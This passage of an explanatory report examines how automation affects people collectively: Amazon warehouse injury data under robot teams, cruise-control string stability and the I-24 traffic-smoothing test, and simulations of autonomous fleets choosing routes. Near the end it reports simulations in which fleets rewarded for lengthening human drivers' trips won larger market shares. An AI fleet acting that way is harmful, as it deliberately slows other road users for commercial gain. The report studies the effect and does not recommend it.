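Koopman rejects netting for a different reason. He expects society to demand that robotaxis be judged incident by incident, even if that is not ideal on utilitarian grounds. This prediction is probably right, and it fits California's freeway ban, which followed incidents in which nobody was hurt. But judging each incident separately would overlook the cars' main benefit, which is the crashes they prevent.

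Most decisions don't require weighing the two harms against each other. A limit on how many cars may wait in one street, or a hotline that someone answers within 30 seconds, would not make any car more likely to hit a pedestrian. Only a few choices, such as how readily a car crosses a dark intersection without asking for help, reduce one harm by increasing the other. For those choices, a regulator needs figures for both harms from the same fleet under the same conditions. Waymo already files the missing figure with the CPUC every three months.

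## Injury statistics: workers beside robot teams

In a traditional Amazon warehouse, managers expected a picker, the worker who takes ordered items off the shelves, to collect about 100 items an hour. Where robots brought the shelves to the picker, managers expected as many as 400, according to Carrier Management (2020), which summarizes an investigation by the news organization Reveal. The robots spare the picker most of the walking and some of the lifting, but the picker stands in one place and makes much the same movement every ten seconds or so.

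Keeping a picker working at a fast pace takes many robots. Suppose each robot needs five minutes for a round trip, and the picker takes three items from each shelf at eight seconds apiece. With one robot, the picker handles 36 items an hour and mostly waits. With ten robots, a shelf arrives every 30 seconds, and the picker handles 360 items an hour with six seconds' rest between shelves. Each robot adds a little to the pace, so any harm from repetition comes from the team's combined effect. Managers contribute too, because they decide how many robots serve a station and how long a picker may pause.

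Robots could therefore make the work safer or more dangerous. Workers who walk and carry less should have fewer falls and fewer injuries from heavy loads, but more repetition should cause more musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, tendons, joints and similar tissues. Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at the workplace-safety regulator OSHA, told Reveal to expect more injuries if robots move products faster and workers have to keep up.

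### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* that robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The study covers more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

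George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) defines a severe injury as one that makes the employee miss work, such as a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that often lead to lighter duties but not to missed work. The article reports that the rise in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods, such as the winter holidays and Amazon's Prime Day sale.

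*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023), the study's working-paper version, lists a method called a triple difference. In an invented example of the simpler double difference, a robotic site has 6 injuries per 100 workers a year at its ordinary pace and 9 at its busy-season pace, while a traditional site has 5 and 6. The busy season adds 3 injuries at the robotic site and 1 at the traditional site, so the double difference is 2. Anything that raises the robotic site's figure by the same amount in both periods, such as stricter record-keeping, cancels out. A triple difference subtracts another such comparison to remove influences that would affect the two groups of sites differently.

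This method is much better than comparing averages, but it cannot remove the effect of other changes that occurred mainly at the robotic sites during the same years. For example, if those sites also hired more inexperienced workers for the holidays, some of the extra injuries would be due to inexperience.

Burtch and colleagues also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting", but some described pick rates two to three times higher than at traditional sites. The routine burned some of them out and made others "zone out". Workers who post online aren't a random sample, so the posts can't show how common these experiences are. But they support the explanation that pace matters, and the researchers conclude that the faster pace explains at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries.

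### More serious injuries at robotic sites

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to robotic warehouses. Reveal obtained internal Amazon records for more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019, which showed higher rates of serious injury at robotic sites in all four years. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) puts the difference at more than 50 per cent. Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020) defines a serious injury as one that required the worker to take time off or work under restrictions. Amazon's warehouses had 7.7 serious injuries per 100 employees in 2019, a third more than in 2016, according to the copy of Reveal's investigation in the AI Incident Database.

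Reveal, as quoted by OnLabor, also found that the serious injury rate at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. Amazon's overall rate rose by only a third from 2016 to 2019, so the company-wide trend cannot explain most of that increase. But Tracy is only one warehouse, and reporters tend to notice the worst cases.

In *Primed for Pain* (2021), the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, repeated the comparison with the figures Amazon files with OSHA. It looked only at warehouses for small and medium-sized items, 46 with robots and 20 without. In 2019 the sites with robots had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, 54 per cent more than the 5.1 at the other sites. The coalition's unions campaign against Amazon's working conditions, but anyone can check the calculation against the public files.

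A follow-up, the Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine*, added data for 2021. The charts in both publications separate lost-time injuries, which kept workers off work, from injuries that led only to light duty. The rates are per 100 full-time workers, and the last two columns also include less serious recorded injuries.

| Year | Lost time, robotic | Lost time, other | Light duty, robotic | Light duty, other | All recorded, robotic | All recorded, other |
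|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| 2018 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the sources define a serious injury differently. Reveal and the unions count a worker who goes on light duty with an injured shoulder as a serious case, while Burtch and colleagues count the same worker as a non-severe one. "Non-severe" is a misleading name for some of these injuries. Amazon recorded about 1.5 million days of light duty for 22,162 cases in 2021, so workers on light duty could not do their normal jobs for an average of 68 days.

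Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement between the academic study and the unions' data. Even if we count only injuries that caused lost time, as the academic study does for severe injuries, the robotic sites in the unions' data did worse than the others from 2017 to 2019 and better in 2020.

The rest of the difference must come largely from how the studies compare sites. The unions compared the average for warehouses with robots to the average for those without. Robotic warehouses may also be larger, busier or newer, and comparing raw averages mixes the effects of these traits with the effect of the robots. The triple difference removes lasting differences between sites, so it could find a benefit that the raw averages hide. The samples also differ, since the unions left out warehouses for bulky goods and those where they could not tell whether there were robots.

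But the academic result may also be biased. In 2018 Amazon began a programme of temporary light-duty jobs for injured workers. From 2018 to 2019, lost-time injuries at the robotic sites fell by 1.8 per 100 workers and light-duty injuries rose by 1.8, so the combined rate did not change. The shift was much smaller at the other sites. Most likely, many robotic sites began giving injured people light work instead of sending them home. If a study uses absence from work to separate severe from non-severe injuries, this change could look like a safety benefit of robots.

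It is hard to say how much of the 40 per cent is due to this relabelling. If the result comes mainly from comparing busy and ordinary weeks within a year, the bias is small, because the light-duty programme applied in both. If it comes from changes over the five years, the bias could be large. The rise in injuries that lead to light duty is better supported, because the unions' raw figures also show it in every year.

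The academic estimates don't imply that robots make warehouses safer overall. If the estimated effects were applied to the non-robotic sites of 2019, severe injuries would fall from 3.7 to 2.2 per 100 workers, and other injuries would rise from 2.5 to 4.4. The total would rise by about 7 per cent, far less than the 44 per cent gap in the raw figures for that year.

### Amazon's own figures

Amazon disputed Reveal's use of "serious injury" and argued that the recovery time it grants workers inflates the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). A generous recovery policy could make Amazon look worse than its competitors. It is less likely to explain the reported difference between Amazon's own robotic and traditional sites, unless the policy differed between them.

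Amazon's own data for 2022 show lower rates of both recordable and lost-time incidents at robotic sites than at non-robotic ones. A recordable incident is one that needs more than first aid or keeps the worker from their normal job. These figures would reverse the 28 per cent gap that the unions found in all recorded injuries a year earlier.

Amazon gives no rates or list of sites with this claim, and the choice of sites could decide the result. Its delivery stations, where workers sort parcels and help load vans, had 9.5 recorded injuries per 100 workers in 2020, compared with 6.3 in the warehouses that pack orders. If Amazon's non-robotic group includes the delivery stations, robotic sites would look safer even if robots had no effect on injuries, so the claim could be true without being good evidence about the risk to pickers.

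Later public figures cover Amazon's warehouses as a whole, so they cannot show whether the gap between robotic sites and the rest closed. The Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023) gives a serious injury rate of 6.6 per 100 workers in 2022, and its *Same Day Injury* (2024) gives 6.1 in 2023. Both were about twice the rate at other companies' warehouses. Amazon told Fortune (2024) that it had cut its recordable injury rate by 28 per cent since 2019, but 2019 was the worst year from 2017 to 2021. Measured from the unions' figure for 2017, the reduction would be about 14 per cent.

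### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, an Amazon team working on Project Elderwand studied how many items a picker at a robotic site could handle before the strain on the lower back became excessive. The team put the limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398, and at some sites they exceeded 3,000.

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under its chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, made these findings public. The team had found that risk passed the recommended level somewhere between 1,690 and 1,940 items, and it set the limit at 1,940, the least strict figure in that range.

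The team proposed enforcing the limit with software that Amazon already used to suggest a 30-second break every hour. If a worker was picking too fast, the software would stop assigning tasks until the worker had rested. The team worried that starting at 25 sites at once might disrupt operations, so it planned a small preliminary trial to measure the disruption. The team said the sample was too small to show whether injuries fell.

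Amazon ran the trial but did not adopt the limit. Its lawyers told the committee that the breaks were not effective, and later cited testimony that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled each person's work. This is a good reason to reject the software but not the limit, because Amazon could have lowered its expected rates instead. Four pickers told the committee that their expected rate was 350 items an hour or more, at least 62 per cent above the limit.

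It is less clear how many injuries the limit would have prevented. The team estimated that it would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 per cent. Picks would fall by exactly that percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate apparently assumes that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. But the same document gives an increase in injury risk of only 0.7 to 0.9 per cent for each additional 100 items. At that rate, 458 fewer items would reduce the risk by about 3 or 4 per cent.

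Varying workers' tasks may reduce injuries more than a moderate limit on picking speed. In a 2021 trial at one Washington warehouse, musculoskeletal disorders fell by half when pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on other work. The average picking rate first fell from 300 to 260 items an hour but ended above 300. The evidence is weak because the trial covered one warehouse for about three months, but the result is consistent with the idea that repetition causes the injuries.

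### Amazon's rebuttal to the Senate report

The rotation trial was part of an internal study, Project Soteria, which analysed data on about 423,000 employees and found that injury risk rose with the speed of work. It recommended longer gaps between the shelves that robots bring. Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check the findings. Core AI found flaws in Soteria's method and concluded the opposite, that people who work faster have fewer injuries. Those averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those averaging 100. Core AI suggested that some workers are both slower and more prone to injury.

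Core AI is probably right that fast and slow workers differ in other ways, but its data could not show that speed is harmless. The team could not follow individuals over time, so somebody who slowed down because of a sore back counted as a slow worker who got hurt. It also had no data on the rates managers expected, and it acknowledged that high targets might make people rush and injure themselves.

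Amazon also points to testimony by Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, that Soteria had not controlled for other possible causes. In Washington State, regulators had cited the company for unsafe working conditions. The agency that heard Amazon's appeal overturned the citations, and the state planned to appeal the decision.

The Senate report is an argument against Amazon, written for a chairman who had long criticized the company. Its 135 interviews were mostly with workers who had come forward themselves, and the committee had only eight internal documents on the studies of speed and injury, partly because Amazon declined to provide more. The quotations from Amazon's own studies are the most useful part of the report, and they are informative even if one rejects the committee's conclusion that Amazon knowingly accepts injuries.

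### Robots or quotas?

From 18 March until October 2020, Amazon took no action against workers for low productivity. This pause allows a rough test. If robots injure people regardless of how fast those people work, the gap in injuries between robotic and other sites should have stayed about the same. Recorded injuries fell by 31 per cent at robotic sites and by about 15 per cent at the others. The gap shrank from 44 per cent in 2019 to 14 per cent in 2020, then widened to 28 per cent in 2021, after enforcement had returned.

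This pattern suggests pressure to work fast accounts for much of the gap. But in 2020 Amazon also allowed unlimited unpaid leave for about two months, and distancing rules changed the work. Only 14 non-robotic sites were left in the group in 2021, so a few warehouses could have moved its average. The remaining 14 per cent might come from repetition at any pace, from the few months when enforcement was active, or from unrelated differences between the buildings.

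An Amazon analysis of data from 2017 to 2022 found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic sites that handle smaller items, but a weak correlation or none in several other parts of the business. An Amazon witness objected that the analysis ignored how long workers had been in the job. If the result is right, working fast does more harm where robots bring the goods to workers, perhaps because a traditional picker rests the arms and back while walking between shelves. Robots and quotas would then cause the injuries together, and dividing the blame between them would make little sense.

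Evidence from other industries also suggests that robots are not harmful in themselves. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarizes research in which robots were associated with fewer work injuries in the United States and Germany and fewer compensation claims in South Korea. In Norwegian factories, however, sick leave rose. These results may not apply to picking, because an industrial robot often takes over the dangerous task, whereas a shelf-carrying robot brings more of the remaining task to a person.

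To separate the two causes, researchers would need each picker's hourly picking rate, target, time in the job and injury dates, from the same warehouses before and after robots arrived. OSHA now releases records of individual injuries, and the unions used them to show that injuries at Amazon rose by as much as 59 per cent around peak periods in 2023. But these records don't include picking rates or targets.

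A better test would keep the robots and give randomly chosen stations a longer gap between shelves. In the example of ten robots, an extra 12 seconds per shelf would reduce the rate from 360 items an hour to 257. If injuries fell at those stations, the slower pace would be the reason, because the robots and the building would be the same. Project Soteria had proposed a pilot with gaps of 10 to 15 seconds. Core AI recommended stopping it, and Amazon did not go ahead.

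## Road experiments: automated cars among human drivers

Traffic researchers have run the kind of test that Amazon did not go ahead with. They change how one or a few cars drive, leave the other drivers alone, and measure the effect on traffic behind them. The cars in these tests have a person at the wheel and automate only speed and following distance. The researchers are studying stop-and-go waves, in which traffic on a busy motorway slows or halts and then speeds up again for no visible reason.

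### How a small dip in speed grows

Suppose the first car in a line slows by 1 metre per second and then recovers. The driver behind reacts slightly late and has to brake harder, so the second car slows by 1.1 metres per second. If each following car increases the drop in speed by 10 per cent, the twentieth car behind the first slows by 1.1^20, or about 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h). If each car instead reduces the drop by 5 per cent, the twentieth slows by 0.95^20, or about 0.36 metres per second.

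No driver in the line would notice either factor. The difference between slowing by 1 and by 1.1 metres per second is about a third of a kilometre per hour, too little to read off a speedometer. A road test of one car would show a smooth ride in both cases. The wave is a combined effect that grows exponentially with the number of cars in a row until the cars at the back stop.

Engineers call a line of cars string stable if no speed disturbance grows as it passes from one car to the next. How much a disturbance grows or shrinks usually depends on how fast the speed changes, so the same car may shrink a slow, gentle dip in speed and enlarge a sharper one. A line that enlarges any kind of disturbance is string unstable.

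Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has set, or keeps a set time gap behind a slower car. A simple model of its behaviour in traffic is

acceleration = *k*₁ × (*s* − *s*₀ − *τv*) + *k*₂ × (*u* − *v*),

where *s* is the distance to the car in front, *s*₀ the distance at standstill, *v* the car's own speed, *u* the speed of the car in front and *τ* the time gap in seconds. The first term corrects the distance and the second matches the speed. In this model, a line of identical cars is string stable exactly when *k*₁*τ*² + 2*k*₂*τ* is at least 2. With *k*₁ = 0.1 and *k*₂ = 0.5, a time gap of 1.2 seconds gives 1.3, so dips grow. A gap of 2 seconds gives 2.4, and they shrink.

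Longer gaps between cars take up road space. At 30 metres per second, with cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 2,630 cars an hour at a gap of 1.2 seconds but only about 1,660 at 2 seconds. A manufacturer that chooses short gaps to save space may create traffic waves.

### Commercial cruise control in a line

Early road tests found that carmakers had not solved this problem. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) fitted a model of this type to a 2015 luxury electric car. The fitted model was string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance, but lines of moderate length still damped some of the disturbances tested. This can happen because the factor depends on the disturbance.

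A larger study, *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), tested seven systems on 2018 cars from two makes. The tests covered more than 1,200 miles of driving and included a line of eight vehicles. All seven systems were string unstable at every following setting, according to the summary in *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020). That database, from the European Commission's research centre, covers test drives with 16 vehicles, 11 of which had commercial cruise control. Its data also cast doubt on whether the systems could keep a line stable.

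Later findings are more mixed. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews conflicting experiments and reports that short time gaps led to unstable behaviour while longer ones promoted stability. This agrees with the model above and need not contradict the result for the seven cars, because even their longest time gap may have been too short to keep traffic stable, given how they brake and accelerate.

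Human drivers are also string unstable, so the useful comparison is between cruise control and the human driving it replaces. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares the two for 24 vehicles following a leader, calculating the percentage difference in fuel use per kilometre between commercial cruise control and human driving for each kind of disturbance. As the title indicates, its conclusion favours human drivers. Fuel use was estimated with a formula for engine power, not measured directly, but the same formula was applied to both groups, so errors in it should matter less for the comparison.

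One plausible reason is that people respond differently from each other and from one moment to the next, whereas 24 copies of one cruise control all respond to a given dip in speed in the same way. If ten cars each enlarge a dip by 10 per cent and ten others each shrink it by 5 per cent, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 over the whole line. If all twenty enlarged it by 10 per cent, it would grow by a factor of about 6.7. A fleet with identical software loses this averaging, so the cars either all enlarge the dip or all shrink it, depending on the rule they share.

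### One controlled car on a ring

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues showed that drivers on a circular track form stop-and-go waves even without an obstacle or junction. Stern and colleagues repeated the test with one controlled car in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017). Their single-lane track was 260 metres in circumference and held 21 or 22 cars. University employees without special training drove the other cars, and a camera in the centre recorded every car's movements.

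In one run a wave was present after 93 seconds, and by 327 seconds the controlled car was damping it. This is good evidence that the car's driving caused the damping, because the researchers changed only how that car drove and kept the track, cars and drivers the same. By contrast, researchers can't rerun the San Francisco blackout without robotaxis to see how much of the gridlock remains.

One controlled car can be enough to make a traffic wave fade on a ring road, because a dip in speed eventually comes back to the car where it started. If 21 human drivers each enlarge the dip by 10 per cent, it returns about 7.4 times as large. The wave will therefore fade if the controlled car passes on less than 13 per cent of each dip that reaches it.

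A controlled car can damp a traffic wave more easily on a ring than on a real road, because no one can change lanes and the car meets the same wave on every lap. On a motorway, the car meets each wave only once, and the wave then moves on through the traffic behind.

### Training cars for Interstate 24

The largest test on an open road took place in the week of 14 November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. CIRCLES, a consortium of American universities working with carmakers, put 100 cars into the morning rush hour for five days. Ninety-seven of the cars used a learned policy to adjust their ordinary cruise control. The main account is by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*.

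*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes policies trained in a simulator built from real drives. An instrumented car had recorded 60 trips towards Nashville, 772 kilometres in all. In the single-lane simulator, the first vehicle repeated the speeds of a recorded trip, followed by one controlled car and then 24 simulated human drivers. The researchers set these drivers' reactions so that waves would grow at speeds below 18 metres per second (40 mph). They trained the policy by trial and error on 50-second pieces of four trips, then tested it on six others.

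For the version that went on the road, the reward at each moment was

*r* = 1 − *c*₁*a*² − *c*₂(*v* − *p*)² − *c*₃*E* − *c*₄*G*.

Here *a* is the car's acceleration, *v* its speed and *p* the speed that a central computer recommends. *E* is the average fuel use of the simulated vehicles, and *G* is 1 if the distance to the car in front is too short or too long and 0 otherwise. The weights *c*₁ to *c*₄ set how much each term counts.

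The fuel term puts an external effect into the reward. In the set-up with 24 followers, the reward counts the fuel used by 25 vehicles, 24 of which belong to other people, so a policy scores well only if it also helps the traffic behind. The reward leaves out drivers in other lanes. It has no term for throughput, the number of cars that pass a point in an hour, although the penalty for long gaps protects throughput indirectly.

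In simulations of 200 vehicles, Lichtlé and colleagues tested an earlier type of policy, which set the car's acceleration directly. The table gives the increase in miles per gallon for all vehicles together, compared with simulated human drivers alone.

| Recorded trip | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4% controlled, lane changes | 10% controlled, no lane changes | 10% controlled, lane changes |
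|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1, free-flowing | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Trip 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Trip 6, many waves | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |
| Average of all six trips | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |

Lichtlé and colleagues report a reduction in energy consumption of over 15 per cent, but their figure is a 15.4 per cent increase in miles per gallon, which means about 13 per cent less fuel. The gains also depend on the simulated drivers. The researchers chose drivers who make traffic waves worse, and calmer ones would leave less fuel to save.

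In the same simulation, however, the policy reduced throughput by 5 per cent on trip 6, with 4 per cent of vehicles controlled and lane changes allowed, because the controlled cars left longer gaps. In a lane that normally carries 1,800 cars an hour, that would leave 90 cars waiting further back after an hour. The simulation does not include the fuel those cars burn.

Training involved only one controlled car at a time, so a policy could have worked well alone but badly in a group. The researchers checked for this in simulation before the road test. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation set-up with eight controlled cars, each with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The team also compared 12 candidate controllers in stop-and-go waves, at a bottleneck and in free-flowing traffic. They wanted one that would save fuel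 in waves without reducing throughput, and do no harm when the road was clear.

### One hundred cars in the rush hour

The road version had much cruder controls than the simulated one. A small computer in each of the 97 cars, all Nissan Rogues, electrically imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons to raise or lower the set speed and choose among three following gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The policy received the car's own speed, the recommended speed, the current settings and whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres ahead, but not that vehicle's distance or speed. The car's original cruise control did the braking and kept its safety functions.

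The researchers also limited the policy to speeds between 20 and 73 mph, and to no more than 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's average speed over the previous second.

The cars sent reports once a second to a central computer and did not communicate with each other. The computer combined their reports with commercial traffic data to recommend speeds. The commercial data were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes in segments of roughly half a mile. A stop-and-go wave typically moves backwards at around 10 mph, so in three minutes it travels about the length of a segment. The cars' own reports were nearly immediate but covered only the places where the cars were.

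More than 150 hired drivers took turns at the wheel, with instructions to keep to assigned routes and lanes. The organizers first considered sending all 100 cars round one loop, but concluded that this would probably overload an exit ramp and could cause a queue back onto the motorway. They split the cars between two partly overlapping routes instead. The single loop could have caused the congestion the experiment was meant to reduce. The organizers found this risk by considering how 100 cars together would affect the ramp, and examining one car would not have revealed it.

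To measure the effect on everyone else, the team used 276 cameras on tall poles along a 4.2-mile stretch of the road. Software traced each vehicle's path from the video, and a model estimated its fuel use from its speed, acceleration and the slope of the road. The cameras recorded benefits as well as harm, while incident reports leave out benefits such as avoided traffic jams.

### What happened to the waves and the fuel

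The waves did not disappear, and the researchers had not expected them to. Lee and colleagues present examples but give no figure for the fuel saved across the whole road, and neither does the abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*. In one example, at about 7:00 on 16 November, two cars with active controllers visibly weakened a wave. It grew again as four cars with inactive controllers passed through it, and then several active ones weakened it once more.

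They also point to a region of high fuel use at about 8:25 the same morning, where all the controllers were inactive. The controllers were active 38 per cent of the time that day and 78 per cent the next, when no similarly large region appeared. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase in active time to drivers being more comfortable with the system and to better communication with the cars.

The 8:25 example is weaker evidence of fuel savings than it appears, because the traffic may have caused the controllers to disengage. Cruise control can disengage when another driver cuts in closely or the car in front brakes hard, and both are likely in heavy stop-and-go traffic. Traffic could therefore explain both the high fuel use and the inactive controllers, even if the controllers saved no fuel. Comparing the two days does not rule this out, since traffic differs from one day to the next.

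The organizers could have separated cause from effect by choosing at random each morning when all the controllers would be on. Comparing all the periods assigned to "on" with all those assigned to "off", even if some controllers had disengaged, would have removed the bias. But the week had only ten hours of peak traffic, so random variation might still have hidden a small saving.

The clearest measurement comes from a single car in the same test. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used a Toyota RAV4 with a controller they designed by hand. The controller computes three accelerations and applies the lowest. The first keeps the car able to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, the second moves the car towards a target speed, and the third responds early but gently when the vehicle ahead slows.

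On the morning of 16 November, the RAV4 drove through a traffic wave in the third of four lanes. Hayat and colleagues compared the variance of speed, a measure of how unevenly vehicles drive, in front of the car and behind it. The variance was 19.6 for vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 for those up to 400 metres behind, or 52 per cent lower. In the far lane, which had no controlled car, the wave went through the whole stretch, which makes it less likely that the wave in the third lane was dying out by itself.

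Speed oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car. When the researchers included everyone up to 1,000 metres behind, the reduction in variance was only 22 per cent, and at 1,400 metres the variance was 5 per cent higher than in front. String instability predicts this regrowth. If a controlled car removes 85 per cent of a dip in speed and each driver behind enlarges what is left by 10 per cent, the dip is back to its original size after 20 cars. With a car every 30 metres, that is 600 metres, though these numbers are invented and the close match is partly luck.

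The 52 per cent figure comes from one car in one wave. Hayat and colleagues measured how unevenly people drove, not how much fuel they used, though smoother driving normally saves fuel.

### Lane changes and too few cars

A car needs room in front to absorb a traffic wave. Suppose the vehicle ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 10 metres per second and 20 seconds at 2. The controlled car could follow at a steady 6 metres per second and never brake, but the gap would grow by 80 metres during each fast phase. In a traffic jam, drivers in the next lane would be tempted to move into that space.

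Each driver who moves into the gap ahead of a controlled car shrinks it and may force the car to brake, which starts a new dip in speed. In the simulations, lane changes halved the gain on trip 5 when 4 per cent of vehicles were controlled. On the free-flowing trip, however, the gain was larger with lane changes, and throughput was highest when human drivers filled the gaps.

Lane changes also make the effect harder to measure. Drivers who leave the controlled car's lane spread some of the smoother flow to other lanes, and drivers who enter it bring in some of the wave. Hayat and colleagues used the far lane instead of the adjacent one for comparison to reduce this mixing.

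The other weakness was the low share of controlled cars. Hayat and colleagues expected 1 to 3 per cent of vehicles to be controlled, or about one for every 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles. Allowing for the time when controllers were inactive, the effective share was roughly 0.4 to 1.1 per cent on 16 November and 0.8 to 2.3 per cent on 17 November. In the simulations, at least 4 per cent of cars were controlled, and they were evenly spaced in one lane. If a wave regrows within about 20 vehicles, controlled cars 100 vehicles apart have no effect on most of the traffic.

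*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses the camera data from the same stretch of road, drawing on more than 500,000 vehicle paths, with four hours of traffic in each day's data. It examines what smoothing could save rather than what the 100 cars saved in 2022.

### From motorways to robotaxis

None of the cars in these tests was driverless, so the results do not carry over directly to a robotaxi fleet. A robotaxi has its own following rule, which could be better or worse than commercial cruise control. An operator could measure that rule the way Gunter and colleagues measured theirs, with a few cars on a closed road. The operator could also fairly easily run the on-and-off experiment that CIRCLES did not, because one update can change the following rule in every car.

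The result would matter most on motorways, because traffic lights on city streets keep breaking up the line of cars. A dip in speed that starts behind a robotaxi in a city may pass through five or six cars before the next red light, where everyone has to stop anyway. At 10 per cent growth per car, the dip would be less than twice its original size by then. The city incidents described earlier, such as cars waiting for remote assistance or lining up on a residential street, have little to do with following distance, so a test of string stability would not have predicted them.

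## Simulations: road fleets that choose routes and parking

Road experiments are limited to the cars that researchers can hire. Even the 100 cars used on Interstate 24 made up only a few per cent of the traffic. To find out what would happen if a third of a town's cars drove themselves, researchers have to simulate the town. They usually have the automated cars steer and brake like the other cars, and study which routes they take and where they wait between trips.

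### Two routes across a river

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulate 1,000 drivers who cross a river every morning by one of two routes. The travel time in minutes depends on *n*, the number of cars on the route:

short route: 5 × (1 + (*n*/500)²)

long route: 15 × (1 + (*n*/800)²)

If every driver knew both times and took the faster route, about 755 would end up on the short route and 245 on the long one. Both trips would take 16.4 minutes, so nobody could save time by switching. Transport researchers call this a user equilibrium.

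The average trip would fall to 14.8 minutes if 600 cars took the short route, at 12.2 minutes each, and 400 took the long one, at 18.75 minutes each. But any one of the 400 could then save more than six minutes by switching, so this split would not last unless somebody enforced it.

The equilibrium is wasteful because drivers do not bear the delay they cause others. If one driver moved from the short route to the long one, each of the other 754 on the short route would save about 1.8 seconds, or nearly 23 minutes in total. Those on the long route would lose about 3 minutes in total. The driver would save other people 20 minutes and lose less than a second, but has no reason to switch.

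Jamróz and colleagues then replace some of the drivers with a fleet. Its operator knows how many people will take each route that day and chooses the split that minimizes the fleet's own total travel time. The remaining drivers keep learning from their daily trips, but each also has a lasting personal preference, so some stay on the long route although it is slower. Without a fleet, about 664 of 1,000 drivers take the short route by the paper's formulas. That route stays nearly four minutes faster, and the average trip takes 15.1 minutes. When a fleet replaces 100 of the drivers, its operator sends every fleet car down the short route. The fleet's trips then average 14.2 minutes, and the remaining drivers' average rises to 15.3.

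When the fleet share exceeds about 25 per cent, the effect on human drivers reverses. That many fleet cars would delay each other on the short route, so the operator sends some of them the long way for the fleet's own benefit. Human drivers then gain even more than the fleet does.

A less reassuring variation let people switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet. Fleets programmed to slow down human drivers ended up with larger market shares than fleets that only minimized their own travel time. This result depends on a simple, invented rule for when people switch, but the commercial motive for slowing down human drivers is plausible.

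### Cars that learn their routes

The river operator calculates the best split from known formulas. Nobody has such formulas for a real town, so in other experiments each automated car learns its route by trial and error.

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates traffic on the street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. For 1,000 simulated days, 1,200 human drivers learned which of three routes suited them. Then 377 of them, or 31 per cent, switched to automated cars. These cars learned for 3,000 days while the remaining human drivers kept their habits, after which both groups adapted for another 2,000 days. The researchers repeated this with six different rewards. The table compares travel times at the end with those before automation.

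| What the automated cars' reward favours | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trips for the car itself | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Short trips for itself and other automated cars | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Short trips for itself and for everyone | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Short trips for itself, long ones for human drivers | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Short trips for everyone, with no extra weight on its own | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
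| Long trips for human drivers | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four rewards led to nearly the same result. The automated cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The average loss of 0.7 per cent is tiny, since an uncongested trip in this network takes at most about three minutes. But drivers travelling between some places lost noticeably more, while others lost nothing or gained.

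The surprising result is in the fifth row, where cars rewarded only for everyone's travel time made traffic slower overall. This is probably because the reward gave each car too little information to tell a good choice from a bad one. The reward was an average over all vehicles that left within five minutes of the car, and one car's choice of route barely changes such an average.

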